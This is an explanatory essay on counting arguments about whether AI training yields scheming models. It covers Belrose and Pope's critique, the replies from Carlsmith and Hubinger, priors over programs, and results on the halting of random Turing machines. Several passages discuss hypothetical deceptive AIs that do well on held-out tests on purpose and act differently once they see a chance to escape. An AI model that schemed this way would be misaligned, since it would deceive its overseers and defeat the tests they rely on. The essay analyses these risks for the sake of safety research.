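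Belrose and Pope work this out for an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add four-digit numbers. Each number can be anything from 0 to 9,999, so there are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8 possible pairs. The sum can be anything from 0 to 19,998, which makes 19,999 possible answers. A function assigns one answer to each pair, so the number of functions is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828.

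The training set has 992 problems. A function that gets all of them right can still give any answer to every other pair, so the number of functions that fit the training set is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561.

Nearly all of these functions are useless for addition. A function drawn uniformly from this set has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new sum right, so it would answer about 5,000 of the remaining 99,999,008 problems correctly. Belrose and Pope found that the share of functions that get more than half of the new problems right was too small for standard high-precision software to compute. A calculation using logarithms puts it at roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000. Yet networks trained on this problem generalise to new sums.

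The count also suggests that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can compute more functions. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better and never worse, if researchers adjust the initial weights and the learning rate to the width. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data and fail on new data, so this result can't be explained by networks being unable to compute the bad functions.

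The parody refutes the uniform measure over behaviours as a model of training. Under that measure, examples give no information about unseen cases, so after 992 sums every answer to the next one is as likely as it was before. Under a uniform measure over programs, examples can be informative about unseen cases. In the toy language with 64 three-instruction programs, suppose we learn that input 0 gives 1 and input 1 gives 2. Of the 256 possible behaviours, 16 fit, and they include every pair of outputs for inputs 2 and 3. Only three of the 64 programs fit, and all three add 1 modulo 4, so input 2 gives 3 and input 3 gives 0.

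Some readers defended counting arguments on these grounds. One commenter on the essay explained that simpler functions correspond to more settings of the weights, so counting weight settings doesn't predict overfitting, even though counting functions does.

Alex Turner, a researcher whose memo on the subject drew on a draft of the essay, also thinks the counting arguments rely on counting the wrong things. A better argument would need an estimate of something like the volume of weight space that leads to scheming. That requires knowing how many ways a network can implement each function, which is much harder than counting functions. Turner doesn't believe anyone understands weight space well enough to make such an estimate, so he thinks the prominent counting arguments provide practically no evidence for scheming.

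He applies this to language models trained on large amounts of text and then adjusted lightly with human feedback. He excludes systems deliberately trained to act as autonomous agents, and he says he isn't arguing that making AI safe is easy. Developers now train AIs to carry out long tasks as agents, so his conclusion doesn't cover some of the systems people worry about most. If nobody can estimate the volume, it can't be used to show that scheming is very unlikely either.

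### Did trial and error solve overfitting?

One reader replied that the parody relies on hindsight. Training a neural network well isn't trivial, and the first attempts probably went wrong in various ways, including overfitting. People then found techniques that avoid overfitting, but that doesn't show anyone was wrong to expect it beforehand. The reader thought we haven't yet found such techniques for scheming.

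Belrose and Pope say that before deep learning, people commonly assumed that a model with more adjustable numbers than data points would overfit. A popular 2006 textbook illustrates the danger with curves. Infinitely many polynomials of high enough degree pass through every data point, and almost all of them are terrible at predicting new ones.

But trial and error can't explain researchers' success if each training method they tried was no better than a draw from the uniform measure over functions. Trying a million such methods would have raised their chance of success from 1 in 10^185,000,000 to about 1 in 10^184,999,994. They succeeded because even their early methods were nothing like uniform draws.

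The reply is stronger against the idea that scheming will be as manageable as overfitting. Researchers detect overfitting by keeping some examples out of training and testing the network on them. A scheming network would deliberately do well on such a test. Progress against overfitting shows that people can fix a fault they can measure, but they may not be able to measure scheming as easily.

### The indifference principle

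Belrose and Pope trace the error in both counting arguments to the indifference principle. They point out that the principle seems to work for coins and dice because people make them to behave that way. Even with a die, applying the principle to its exact orientation at rest gives a wrong answer, because it makes every orientation equally likely, and dice almost never come to rest on a corner. Dividing the outcomes into only "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a 50 per cent chance. Philosophers know several such problems, including Bertrand's paradox, and Belrose and Pope quote the philosopher Michael Huemer as saying that the most common response is probably to declare the principle false.

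The strict counting argument doesn't survive this objection, and Carlsmith had already made much the same point with his Chinese and Mexican restaurants.

Without the principle, we lose a reason to think schemers are likely, but we don't gain a reason to think they are unlikely. Belrose and Pope remark that we might then think training is strongly biased towards non-schemers, even if there are more schemers, but we might also think it is biased towards schemers. To decide, we need to know something about training, just as we know a die's six faces are equally likely because of its symmetrical shape and the way it tumbles.

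### Does an AI have a goal slot?

Huemer himself defends a restricted version of the principle. When one variable explains another, he would apply indifference only to the explanatory variable. This might save the argument about schemers from the parody. Suppose an AI has a "goal slot", which holds its goal, and a separate engine that works out how to achieve that goal. The goal then explains the behaviour, so one could spread probability evenly over goals without spreading it evenly over behaviours. Armstrong's AI with a replaceable utility function works like this.

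Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's version too, and they doubt that training would produce a goal slot. A network that could switch to any goal would have to keep much information that is useless for its current goal, and it couldn't take shortcuts that suit its actual tasks. They say that training a whole network for a task generally works better in practice than assembling it from separately trained modules. They expect training to produce many habits that depend on context. On their view, a goal is a way of describing the resulting behaviour, and there is no further fact about what the AI really wants.

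Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit objective inside an AI might not work like a goal. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many operation plans. A classifier estimates the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. The system could be described as wanting to avoid lawsuits. If it considered vastly more plans, they expect it would start to exploit quirks in the classifier, for example by telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to pick plans to blackmail the hospital or hack the server, because a classifier trained on ordinary medical plans wouldn't give those plans the lowest scores.

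This is a plausible account of that system, and it shows that optimising harder for an internal score doesn't have to produce a coherent ambition. But a hospital that never operates is still a failure. The example also has little bearing on the kind of AI Carlsmith assumes, which understands its situation and plans towards an aim.

Belrose and Pope find the same mistake in an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. He asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at little black dots, which in nature are often flies. Natural selection can't favor one aim over the other, and Fodor treated this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no precise inner aim to find. In their view, evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for AIs.

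This is fair enough for frogs in a pond, but if someone rolls black pellets past a frog, what it snaps at matters a great deal. Belrose and Pope accept that it is a major open question which patterns from training will have the most influence in unfamiliar situations. Even if we describe AIs by their behaviour, we still need to know how they will behave in those situations. One commenter added that people will deliberately design AIs with goals in the ordinary sense, and that some of those goals will not be the ones the designers intended.

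Their objection therefore counts against anyone who pictures training as filling in a blank with a goal from a long list, but not against Armstrong's claim that such an AI is possible.

### Carlsmith's reply

In comments on an early draft of the essay, Carlsmith said he found the hazy counting argument, about the many ways to end up a schemer, more compelling than the strict one. Belrose and Pope think the hazy version also relies on indifference, applied to an ill-defined set of "ways". In their parody of it, there seem to be many ways for a model to overfit and still do well in training, so overfitting deserves substantive weight unless there is some further reason against it. They say a great deal of evidence now contradicts that conclusion.

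This parody is weaker than the original one, because its conclusion was reasonable before the evidence came in. Someone who knew nothing about how large networks behave should have taken overfitting seriously and tested for it. Carlsmith asks for the same attitude towards scheming. Belrose and Pope need evidence about scheming in particular to answer him.

They briefly argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. They add that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues show that it could escape. These are claims about how training works, so they are the right kind of reply. But one commenter points out that a powerful AGI would have to be capable of deception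 and long-term planning anyway. Asking what such an AI will do already assumes that training overcame these obstacles.

Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AIs at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Carlsmith's estimate was 25 per cent, but for a narrower class of models. One critic of the essay agreed that both versions of the counting argument are weak, but thought that the hazy one is still slight evidence for scheming and that 0.1 per cent is far too confident. Developers might also reward deception by mistake, a risk that doesn't depend on a counting argument. The parody gives good reason to put little weight on the hazy argument, but it can't support a figure as low as 0.1 per cent.

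### Proteins and tornadoes

Gyges compares counting arguments about AI with those creationists use against evolution. Creationists count the possible arrangements of a protein, say that the fraction that works is as small as 1 in 10^77 or 1 in 10^150, and conclude that nature could never have found a working one. Their best-known image for this is a tornado assembling a Boeing 747.

The mistake is to calculate the chance of getting everything right at once. A lock with 100 dials of ten digits each has 10^100 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, anyone can open the lock in at most 900 turns. Evolution also keeps partial successes. Gyges adds that working designs tend to resemble one another. The proteins we use to see red and green are about 96 per cent similar, so it is fairly easy to get one from the other.

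Gyges finds the same error in a 2024 paper by van Rooij and colleagues, who argue that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. They illustrate this with a fifteen-minute conversation, which has about 10^270 possible situations. He replies that almost all of those are nonsense that no reasonable algorithm would check, and that a phone's autocorrect also works without checking every possibility.

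Gyges makes a similar case about AI safety. Developers start from existing systems and from data that people produced, and they can study each system before building the next. A civil engineer can tell whether a bridge will hold without considering every arrangement of steel and concrete. Gyges grants that an AI could easily have goals hostile to people and that careless developers could cause a disaster, but he rejects the claim that disaster is practically certain.

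The comparison works against anyone who infers that certainty from the size of the space of minds, but it fits Bensinger and Carlsmith less well. Creationists say that selection can't find anything that works, whereas Bensinger and Carlsmith assume that it will and ask what else is true of the result. Evolution found working proteins, including the toxins in snake venom. A smooth path to things that work also leads to things that work but are bad for us, unless we select against those too.

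### A better measure may not be a safer one

If the uniform measure over functions is wrong, one might replace it with a measure that favours simple functions or simple goals. Some commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay argue that this wouldn't help. One says that an AI specification reading "the goal is" takes fewer symbols than one reading "the goal is helpfulness", and that an AI given the shorter one may take its goal from whatever random data is in memory. Or the AI might get the simplest possible goal, perhaps something like making everything black. Another commenter says that most of the probability goes to goals that differ from human values under every reasonable measure we can define.

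Neither commenter calculates such a measure, and the shortest phrase in English isn't necessarily what a network learns most easily. The commenters are still right that a preference for simplicity isn't a preference for what people want.

A third commenter objects that once we weight goals by simplicity, the number of possible goals no longer matters much. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, we can be confident that its chance of heads is within a few percentage points of 60 per cent, even though almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong. In the same way, training data can make one goal much more probable than all the others combined.

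The same commenter cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the AI learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in a couple of per cent of training episodes, the AI learned to go for the coin. A vast number of strange policies would also have fitted those episodes, and a uniform draw from them would almost certainly have produced one that was useless elsewhere. A uniform draw would not have produced the original mistake either, because "go right" is a simple rule that works in level after level. The bias towards simple rules that makes networks generalise also led this one to the wrong goal.

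## The argument that selection updates a starting measure

The AI that went right instead of collecting the coin could have learned either rule, since both fitted its early training. Which one it learned depended on what its training method tended to produce when the data fitted both. Some people see the whole dispute about random programs this way. They start with a measure over programs or goals, and treat design, testing and training as evidence that changes it.

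Carlsmith takes roughly this position in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay on the AI Optimists blog. He says that a counting argument might be enough to worry someone who knows nothing about the biases of training, but that direct evidence about those biases could still make schemers seem quite unlikely. He also asks what his critics would use instead of indifference. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, one might start by giving a resident, Mortimer P. Snodgrass, a chance of about 1 in 1,000, even though nobody chose the murderer by a fair lottery. A detective would start near that figure and then revise it using evidence such as fingerprints.

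### The odds formula

The odds of A to B are the probability of A divided by the probability of B. If A and B are two kinds of program that might come through some process of selection, then

posterior odds of A to B = prior odds of A to B × (chance that A survives ÷ chance that B survives).

The starting measure gives the prior odds of A against B, and selection changes them to the posterior odds by a form of Bayes' theorem. The probability of drawing an A that survives is the probability of drawing an A times the chance that an A survives, and the same goes for B. Dividing the first product by the second shows that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of A's survival chance to B's. If A starts out nine times as common as B, but B survives 90 per cent of the time and A only 10 per cent, the two end up equally likely.

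For neural networks, the formula is a model that could be wrong, because gradient descent doesn't draw finished networks and throw some away. Researchers have tested the formula by sampling networks at random.

One kind of training does have this form, at least in theory. Developers often take a language model, reward some of its outputs and penalise it for moving far from its original probabilities, with what they call a KL penalty. In a footnote to the AI Optimists essay, Belrose and Pope say that this is better viewed as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. For the model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty,

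new odds of output A to output B = original odds × e^((reward of A − reward of B) ÷ β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model is ten times as likely to give a blunt answer as a polite one. If both earn the same reward, the odds stay at ten to one. If β is 1 and the polite answer earns 3 points more, the polite answer becomes about twice as likely as the blunt one, because e^3 is about 20.

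Real training only approximates this balance, and the measure is over outputs, so it doesn't determine which goals lie behind them. Still, two of the strongest critics of counting arguments describe a common training method as updating a starting measure. They object to taking a uniform measure as the default.

### Bits of selection

Picking out a class of programs with measure p takes log2(1/p) bits of selection, where each bit halves the remaining measure. Picking Mortimer out of 1,000 people takes about 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. The creationists' figure of 1 in 10^77 for a working protein comes to only 256 bits.

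Those bits can arrive a few at a time. The lock with 100 clicking dials takes 332 bits to open, and each dial supplies 3.3 of them. Gyges similarly describes evolution as a process in which selection removes noise and adds information each time a mutation spreads or dies out. We can therefore use a tiny p to work out how much selection is necessary, but we have to look at the process itself to see whether it supplies that much.

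Sometimes selection clearly supplies too little information to explain the result, and the starting measure must account for the rest. In the addition experiment, getting more than half of the new sums right would take roughly 615 million bits under the uniform measure over functions. The 992 training examples supply about 14,000 bits under that measure, none of them about the new sums. The network learned to add anyway, so its training must have favoured functions like addition from the start.

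The number of bits also matters less than which candidates they distinguish. If A and B are equally likely to pass a test, the ratio in the formula is 1, and passing the test leaves their relative odds unchanged, even if the test supplied 30 bits by eliminating a billion other candidates. Likewise, selecting for reward doesn't change the odds between a schemer and an honest AI that would earn the same reward on every task.

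Selection cannot find anything that has zero probability in the starting measure. For example, none of the 64 three-instruction programs in the toy language always outputs 3, so testing only those programs will never find one that does.

### Testing the toy programs

Suppose a tester wants a program in the toy language that computes 2x + 2 for input x. Arithmetic wraps around at 4, so the outputs for inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 should be 2, 0, 2 and 0. The tester draws a three-instruction program at random and tries it only on inputs 0 and 2, where the right answer is 2 both times.

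Seven of the 64 programs pass. Four compute 2x + 2:

- add 1, double, do nothing
- add 1, do nothing, double
- do nothing, add 1, double
- double, add 1, add 1

The other three always output 2, whatever the input:

- double, add 1, double
- set to 0, add 1, add 1
- set to 0, add 1, double

The prior odds that a program is the intended kind were 4 to 3. Both kinds always pass, so the posterior odds are also 4 to 3, and a program that passes has a 4/7 chance, or 57 per cent, of being the intended kind.

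The intended programs have measure 4/64, or 1/16, so picking them out takes 4 bits. The test on input 0 leaves 10 of the 64 programs and supplies 2.68 bits. The test on input 2 leaves 7 of those 10 and supplies another 0.51 bits. Repeating either test adds nothing. A test on input 1 supplies the last 0.81 bits, because the intended function, 2x + 2, gives 0 there and the other three programs give 2.

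Until then, the answer depends on the starting measure:

| Starting measure | Odds of "2x + 2" to "always 2" | Intended share after the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over three-instruction programs | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| Equal weight for each of the 11 behaviours that these programs compute | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Programs of one, two and three instructions, with total weights in the ratio 4:2:1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
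| Uniform over four-instruction programs | 11 to 23 | 32% |
| Length-weighted, with programs of every length | 7 to 5 | 58% |

The 80 per cent in the third row comes mostly from one short program. No single instruction passes both tests. Of the 16 two-instruction programs, only "add 1, double" passes, and it computes 2x + 2. Programs of that length share a total weight of 2, so it gets 2/16. The four intended programs of three instructions add 4/64, which brings the intended total to 12/64. The three that always output 2 have a total of 3/64.

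With four instructions, the intended behaviour becomes the less likely one. "Set to 0" erases the effect of whatever came before it, so adding any instruction in front of "set to 0, add 1, add 1" still gives a program that always outputs 2. The intended programs can be varied in fewer ways. For the same reason, allowing programs of every length lowers the share from 80 to 58 per cent, even though each longer program has little weight.

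All five measures in the table are reasonable ways to describe a random toy program, and after identical tests they give the intended behaviour a share of anywhere from about a third to four fifths. One more test, on input 1 or input 3, makes the intended behaviour certain under all five. A measure over all 256 conceivable behaviours would give it a share of only 1 in 16 after the original tests, since the outputs for inputs 1 and 3 could still be anything, and it would take both further tests to make it certain. The starting measure is worth arguing about only while nobody can run such tests.

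### Three ways to draw a chord

Bertrand's paradox shows that a measure can be ambiguous even when the question sounds precise. Suppose an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle. The problem is to find the probability that a randomly chosen chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

We can pick two random points on the circle and join them. We can then turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.

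Or one can pick a random radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. This chord is longer than a side if the point lies in the half of the radius nearer the centre, so the probability is 1/2.

One can also pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord with that point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls within a circle with the same center and half the radius. This inner circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is now 1/4.

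Each method spreads probability evenly over one feature of the chord (endpoints, distance or midpoint), and the indifference principle provides no basis for choosing among them. The puzzle disappears once somebody specifies how they will draw the chord.

In May 2026, a LessWrong post applied this to the goals of AI systems. Its author thinks that many arguments about superintelligence rest on an unstated assumption of a uniform measure over possible goals. The author compares describing a complicated future AI by its goal alone to describing a chord by its midpoint, and also to using a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. If friendly goals occupy a tiny corner of the space, that might be a result of how the space was mapped.

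In the comments, the author says counting arguments should be treated as some evidence, perhaps more than Belrose and Pope allow, but as weaker evidence the further they are from how developers train AI systems.

Good evidence can make the choice of measure unimportant. The three methods start with odds of 1 to 2, 1 to 1 and 1 to 3 that the chord is long. Suppose an instrument reports "long", and is 100 times as likely to do so for a long chord as for a short one. The odds become 50 to 1, 100 to 1 and about 33 to 1, which are all probabilities of about 97 to 99 per cent. One commenter similarly argued that people who assumed different methods would converge given enough data. Another answered that this works because everyone already agrees on what they are measuring. People have neither an agreed way to measure an AI's goal nor an instrument that reports it.

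### Do nearly all measures make friendly goals rare?

The main objection to the post came from a commenter who granted that there is no single correct measure but argued that the same problem then applies to the choice of measure. There are many ways to spread probability over possible minds, the commenter argued, and almost none give much to minds that value human happiness. Making friendly goals common would require putting a lot of specific information into the measure.

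The commenter took up the author's example of an AI that wants to spend all its time building anime catgirls. If a value function were drawn at random, with shorter ones more likely, the commenter would bet at about a million to one against getting that AI. The commenter thought it would be odd to call the chance 50-50 just because we are ignorant. The commenter also imagined every possible setting of the weights in an enormous neural network. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, and a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly.

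This has some force, because the chord probabilities differ by a factor of two at most, and if every plausible measure over goals gave a figure like 1 in 10^1000, disagreements of that size wouldn't matter. But the author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, and it needs a measure over measures. The commenter's "almost" has the same problem as before. The commenter can fairly say that the simple measures people have thought of so far don't favour human happiness, and that it would be surprising if one did without somebody designing it to.

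The author's better reply is an analogy with legs. The author supposes that, of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, nearly all would produce blobs of brain or other thinking tissue, and only a vanishing fraction would produce legs. Someone who reasoned from that fraction would expect intelligent animals to have no legs. Yet it turned out not to be very hard for a selection process to produce legs repeatedly. The author says we don't really know how hard it is to set up a process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill us.

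In terms of the odds formula, legs were rare in the starting measure, but animals with legs were much more likely to survive on land. The example shows that "rare among possible minds" does not by itself imply "unlikely to be built". It is less reassuring about AI, because friendliness might not help an AI in training the way legs helped those animals.

The two disagree less than this suggests. The commenter gave figures for the whole process, describing them as the first numbers that came to mind. A random neural-network superintelligence might have a 1 in 10^9999 chance of being friendly. Starting from a network trained on large amounts of text might raise that to about 20 per cent, averaged over wide uncertainty, and later training might raise it to about 50 per cent. The commenter concluded that almost all the work is in finding out how the details of training change the distribution.

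Raising a probability from 1 in 10^9999 to one half takes about 33,000 bits of evidence, or four kilobytes, which is far less data than a language model trains on. So even a probability that small isn't by itself a reason for despair. But the data would have to distinguish friendly AIs from unfriendly ones that behave the same in training, and we can't judge from the size of the dataset whether it does.

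The author was reluctant to put a number on the question before knowing more about the process, and mentioned Knightian uncertainty, which one can't express as a probability. The commenter replied with a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does, to be settled in some other reality where the winner can collect. Taking the bet implies only that one puts the chance of survival above about 1 in 100 billion. The author accepted having some implied probabilities, and said they were least willing to bet when the odds are near 50-50.

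### Evan Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, replied to Belrose and Pope in the thread under their AI Optimists essay. He agrees that networks don't usually overfit and that a count which predicts overfitting must be wrong. He says the mistake is counting functions instead of the programs or weight settings that compute them.

Hubinger compares two programs. One needs n bits and then stops. The other needs 2n bits for its main logic and has m further bits that fix what it does on inputs outside the training data. Let n be 10 and m be 5. If the machine reads its program from an endless string of coin flips, the short program is 1,024 times as likely as the long one. Of the possible first 25 flips, 2^15, or 32,768, begin with the short program, and only 2^5, or 32, begin with the long program's main logic. Counting behaviours instead seems to favour the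 long program by 32 to 1, since its 5 free bits allow 2^5 variants. But that count leaves out the 15 flips after the short program. They do nothing, but they can take any value, and Hubinger says one has to count them.

Hubinger gives the same answer in a puzzle about fitting a line through some data points. He says a line can be implemented in many ways, since one can write it differently or take the simplest version and add comments to it forever. He therefore rejects the argument that a learner will memorise the points separately because there are many ways to memorise them and only one way to implement a line. The same is true in the toy language, where three of the four intended programs are "add 1, double" with a "do nothing" somewhere.

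Belrose and Pope used overfitting to discredit the argument about schemers. Hubinger thinks that when one counts correctly, the argument about overfitting fails and the one about schemers survives. Imagine an AI with a world model, a search procedure and an objective, and suppose that a deceptive AI and an aligned one need the same world model and search procedure. They then differ only in the bits that specify the objective:

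- The simplest aligned objective takes a bits.
- A deceptive AI needs some long-term objective. Saying that the objective is long-term takes l bits, and saying which one it is takes b more.

Hubinger assumes that l < a < l + b. If a is 20, l is 12 and b is 15, the simplest aligned objective takes 20 bits and the simplest complete deceptive one takes 27. But an aligned AI needs all 20 of its bits to be right, which has probability 2^-20. A deceptive AI needs only its first 12 to be right, because any long-term objective will give it a reason to deceive. That has probability 2^-12, so deception is 256 times as likely. Both kinds of AI do well in training, so by the odds formula, training leaves that ratio unchanged.

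The calculation is correct, and it answers the objection that every such argument also predicts overfitting. Hubinger says the lack of overfitting is the whole reason to expect deception, because he thinks deception is a simple strategy of the sort that networks find. But the conclusion depends on l being smaller than a, which he assumes and says is open to dispute. If l were 24 instead of 12, the same arithmetic would make the aligned AI 16 times as likely as the deceptive one.

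One commenter pointed out that Hubinger had also assumed that only one non-deceptive objective does well in training. Many things might correlate closely enough with reward, and an AI could have any of them as a goal without scheming. With the numbers above, 256 different non-deceptive objectives of 20 bits each would make the odds even. Hubinger agreed that his model left this out and defended it as the simplest possible version.

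One of the essay's authors replied that a measure favouring short programs is not an indifference principle, because it assumes a great deal about what is likely. Hubinger answered that he is indifferent between 0 and 1 for each bit the machine reads, and that the preference for short programs follows from that. This part of the dispute is mostly about the word "indifference". More seriously, the same author objected that there is no reason to expect reasoning about Turing machines to apply to neural networks. Another critic in the thread doubted that a network can be split into a world model, a search procedure and an objective, which is close to the essay's objection to goal slots.

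Hubinger accepts that real training isn't purely a preference for simplicity, and calls his measure a reasonable first pass. He said he would have been much happier with an earlier draft of the essay, which explained the error as counting functions instead of weight settings. He would like to run the count over the weights of actual networks, but he doesn't think anyone understands those networks well enough. Turner almost entirely discounts these arguments for the same reason. Hubinger instead reasons with whatever realistic substitutes he can find, such as measures that favour small circuits or fast programs.

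## Do typical programs halt?

Whether typical programs halt is one of the few questions about random programs that mathematicians have answered with theorems. These theorems show how much the answer depends on the programming language.

Turing proved that no method can correctly decide whether every program halts, but a method could still be right about nearly all of them. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2007) formalizes "nearly all" by calling a set of inputs generic if its share of all inputs up to size n tends to one as n grows. A problem is generically solvable if some procedure never gives a wrong answer and gives an answer on every input in a generic set, though it may run forever on the rest.

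One of their examples is the Post correspondence problem. The input is a list of pairs of words, and the task is to decide whether one can pick pairs from the list, with repeats allowed, so that the first words joined together spell the same string as the second words joined together. No algorithm answers this correctly for every list. But in any solution, one word of the first chosen pair must be the beginning of the other, because both strings start with the same letters. If the list has no such pair, the answer is no. By their formula, at most about 1 in 2,500 random lists of 20 pairs contains such a pair, if the words have up to 20 letters from a two-letter alphabet. The problem is easy on almost all random lists because one random word is rarely the beginning of another. Anyone who uses the problem to encode something interesting needs one of the rare lists that contain such a pair.

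### Machines that fall off the tape

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* that the halting problem is generically solvable for one common kind of Turing machine. The machine's tape has a first cell and continues forever to the right, and each cell holds a 0 or a 1. The machine has n states and a separate halt state. For each of the n states and each symbol the head can read, a table gives the next state, the symbol to write and whether to move left or right. The head starts on the first cell of a tape filled with 0s. If it ever moves left from the first cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends.

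The table has 2n entries. Each entry specifies one of n + 1 next states, one of two symbols and one of two directions, so it can be filled in 4(n + 1) ways. This gives (4(n + 1))^(2n) programs with n states, and Hamkins and Miasnikov weight them all equally.

They first count the programs in which no entry leads to the halt state. Each entry then has only 4n possibilities, so the share of such programs is

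(4n)^(2n) ÷ (4(n + 1))^(2n) = (n/(n + 1))^(2n).

As n grows, (n/(n + 1))^n tends to 1/e, so the share of machines with no entry leading to the halt state tends to 1/e², or about 13.5 per cent. The share is 25 per cent for machines with one state, 14.9 per cent for ten states and 13.7 per cent for a hundred. The limit is plausible because each of the 2n entries has a 1/(n + 1) chance of leading to the halt state, so on average about two do, and the chance that none does is about e^-2. The tables of these machines are enough to show that they never halt.

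The other 86.5 per cent contain an instruction to halt, but almost none of them reach it. When a machine enters a state for the first time, its run so far has not depended on that state's table entries. Of all the programs that would have produced the same run up to that point, exactly half move left next and half move right. As long as the machine keeps entering new states, its head is equally likely to move left or right at each step, whatever its earlier moves.

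This is a random walk that starts at the edge of the tape, and George Pólya proved that such a walk eventually falls off with probability one. Half of the walks fall off at the first step, 62.5 per cent by the third and about 92 per cent by the hundredth.

The machine's moves stop being like coin flips once it returns to a state it has already used, because its move there may already be determined. But large machines rarely return to a state early on. After a hundred steps, a machine with a million states has used about a hundred of them, so the next state is almost certainly new. The chance that it is the halt state is about one in a million. One can therefore choose a number of steps long enough for almost every walk to fall off the tape, and then choose n large enough that almost no machine repeats a state or halts within that many steps. So the typical machine falls off the tape before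 it halts or repeats a state.

Hamkins and Miasnikov's tester simply runs the program for n steps, by which time the machine must have halted, fallen off or repeated a state. The tester gives an answer if the machine halts or falls off before repeating a state, and otherwise gives none.

The share of machines in that last group shrinks slowly as the number of states grows. It is about 8 per cent for machines with 10,000 states and drops below 1 per cent only at around 45 million states, according to a rough calculation from the random walk.

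Hamkins and Miasnikov count a machine that falls off the tape as not having halted, so almost no program halts by their definition. They point out that almost every program would halt if falling off counted as halting, even though the machines would behave the same way.

They also show that when the input is a row of 1s, almost every machine halts for only finitely many lengths of the row. The head typically falls off the tape after reading a few of the 1s, so it also falls off on any longer row. Typical programs in the toy language ignored their input too.

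### An edge to fall from

The proof requires an edge that a random walk is sure to reach. Hamkins and Miasnikov extend it to tapes with more symbols, to several tapes under a single head, and to heads that move over half or a quarter of an infinite plane. The proof also works on a whole plane if one cell is broken and stops the machine, since a random walk on a plane visits every cell with probability one. It doesn't extend to three dimensions in this way, because a random walk there might never reach the broken cell.

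The proof doesn't work for tapes that are infinite in both directions, which are also common, or for machines that can carry on after trying to move off the end. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this unsatisfactory because they don't want results about computability to depend on such details. They asked whether the theorem also holds for two-way tapes, and Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, still described the question as open. For machines with two-way tapes, Hamkins and Miasnikov's result covers only the 13.5 per cent of programs that have no way to halt.

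They also warn that if strings with syntax errors count as C++ programs that do nothing, almost all C++ programs do nothing. In *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, Valmari (2013) calls this "an anomaly stealing the result", and he thinks the edge of the tape is another example. The theorem is true, but for a reason that has little to do with what people wanted to know.

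Valmari illustrates this with an invented language, SpaciousC++. A program whose first half is all spaces runs as ordinary C++, and any other program halts at once. Adding enough spaces to the front of any C++ program converts it to SpaciousC++, so the language is as powerful as C++. But very few programs of a given length start with that many spaces, so a halting tester that only checks for the spaces is right about almost all of them.

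*Universality and Almost Decidability* (Calude and Desfontaines, 2015) shows that the same computations can be easy or hard to test for halting, depending on how they are listed. Suppose the programs of some general-purpose language are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one new language, program 1 is at position 1, program 2 at position 4, program 3 at position 9, and every position that isn't a square holds a program that halts immediately. Only 1,000 of the first million positions are squares, so it is trivial to tell that the programs at the other 99.9 per cent halt.

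In another new language, program 1 sits at every odd position, program 2 at every position divisible by 2 but not by 4, program 3 at every position divisible by 4 but not by 8, and so on. Copies of program n therefore fill a share 2^-n of all positions. A generic set must contain at least one copy of every program, because a set with no copies of program n has a share of at most 1 - 2^-n. If a tester never made a mistake and answered on a generic set, one could run it in parallel on all the copies of any program until it answered for one of them. That would solve the halting problem for the original language, which is impossible.

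### A probability distribution over running times

Calude and Stay draw an N-bit program uniformly and also draw a running time at random, assuming a computable probability distribution over all possible running times. For any k, they can compute a time T such that a program still running at T has a probability below 2^-k of ever halting. For k = 20, this probability is less than one in a million.

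As Valmari points out, this follows almost directly from the assumption. The probabilities of all the running times must add up to 1, so very long times together can't have much probability. If time i has probability 2^-i, for example, the chance of drawing a time later than step 20 is 2^-20, or about one in a million. This doesn't mean that only one in a million of the programs still running at step 20 will ever halt. Most useful programs take longer than 20 steps, and one would have to study how long they run to find a distribution that suits them.

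In the example Calude and Stay work out, T is k plus a constant and doesn't depend on the program's length. This makes it even harder to believe that the distribution describes how long programs take to run.

Calude and Stay defend the assumption with an argument about the exact time at which a program stops. A few extra bits are enough to make any program count its own steps and print the total. The stopping time of an N-bit program can therefore be described in slightly more than N bits, while most very large numbers have no description that short. They conclude that the times at which N-bit programs can stop are extremely rare among large numbers. This is correct, but it also follows from the fact that there are only 2^N programs of N bits, which can stop at no more than 2^N different times. Every program that is still running could still halt at one of those rare times.

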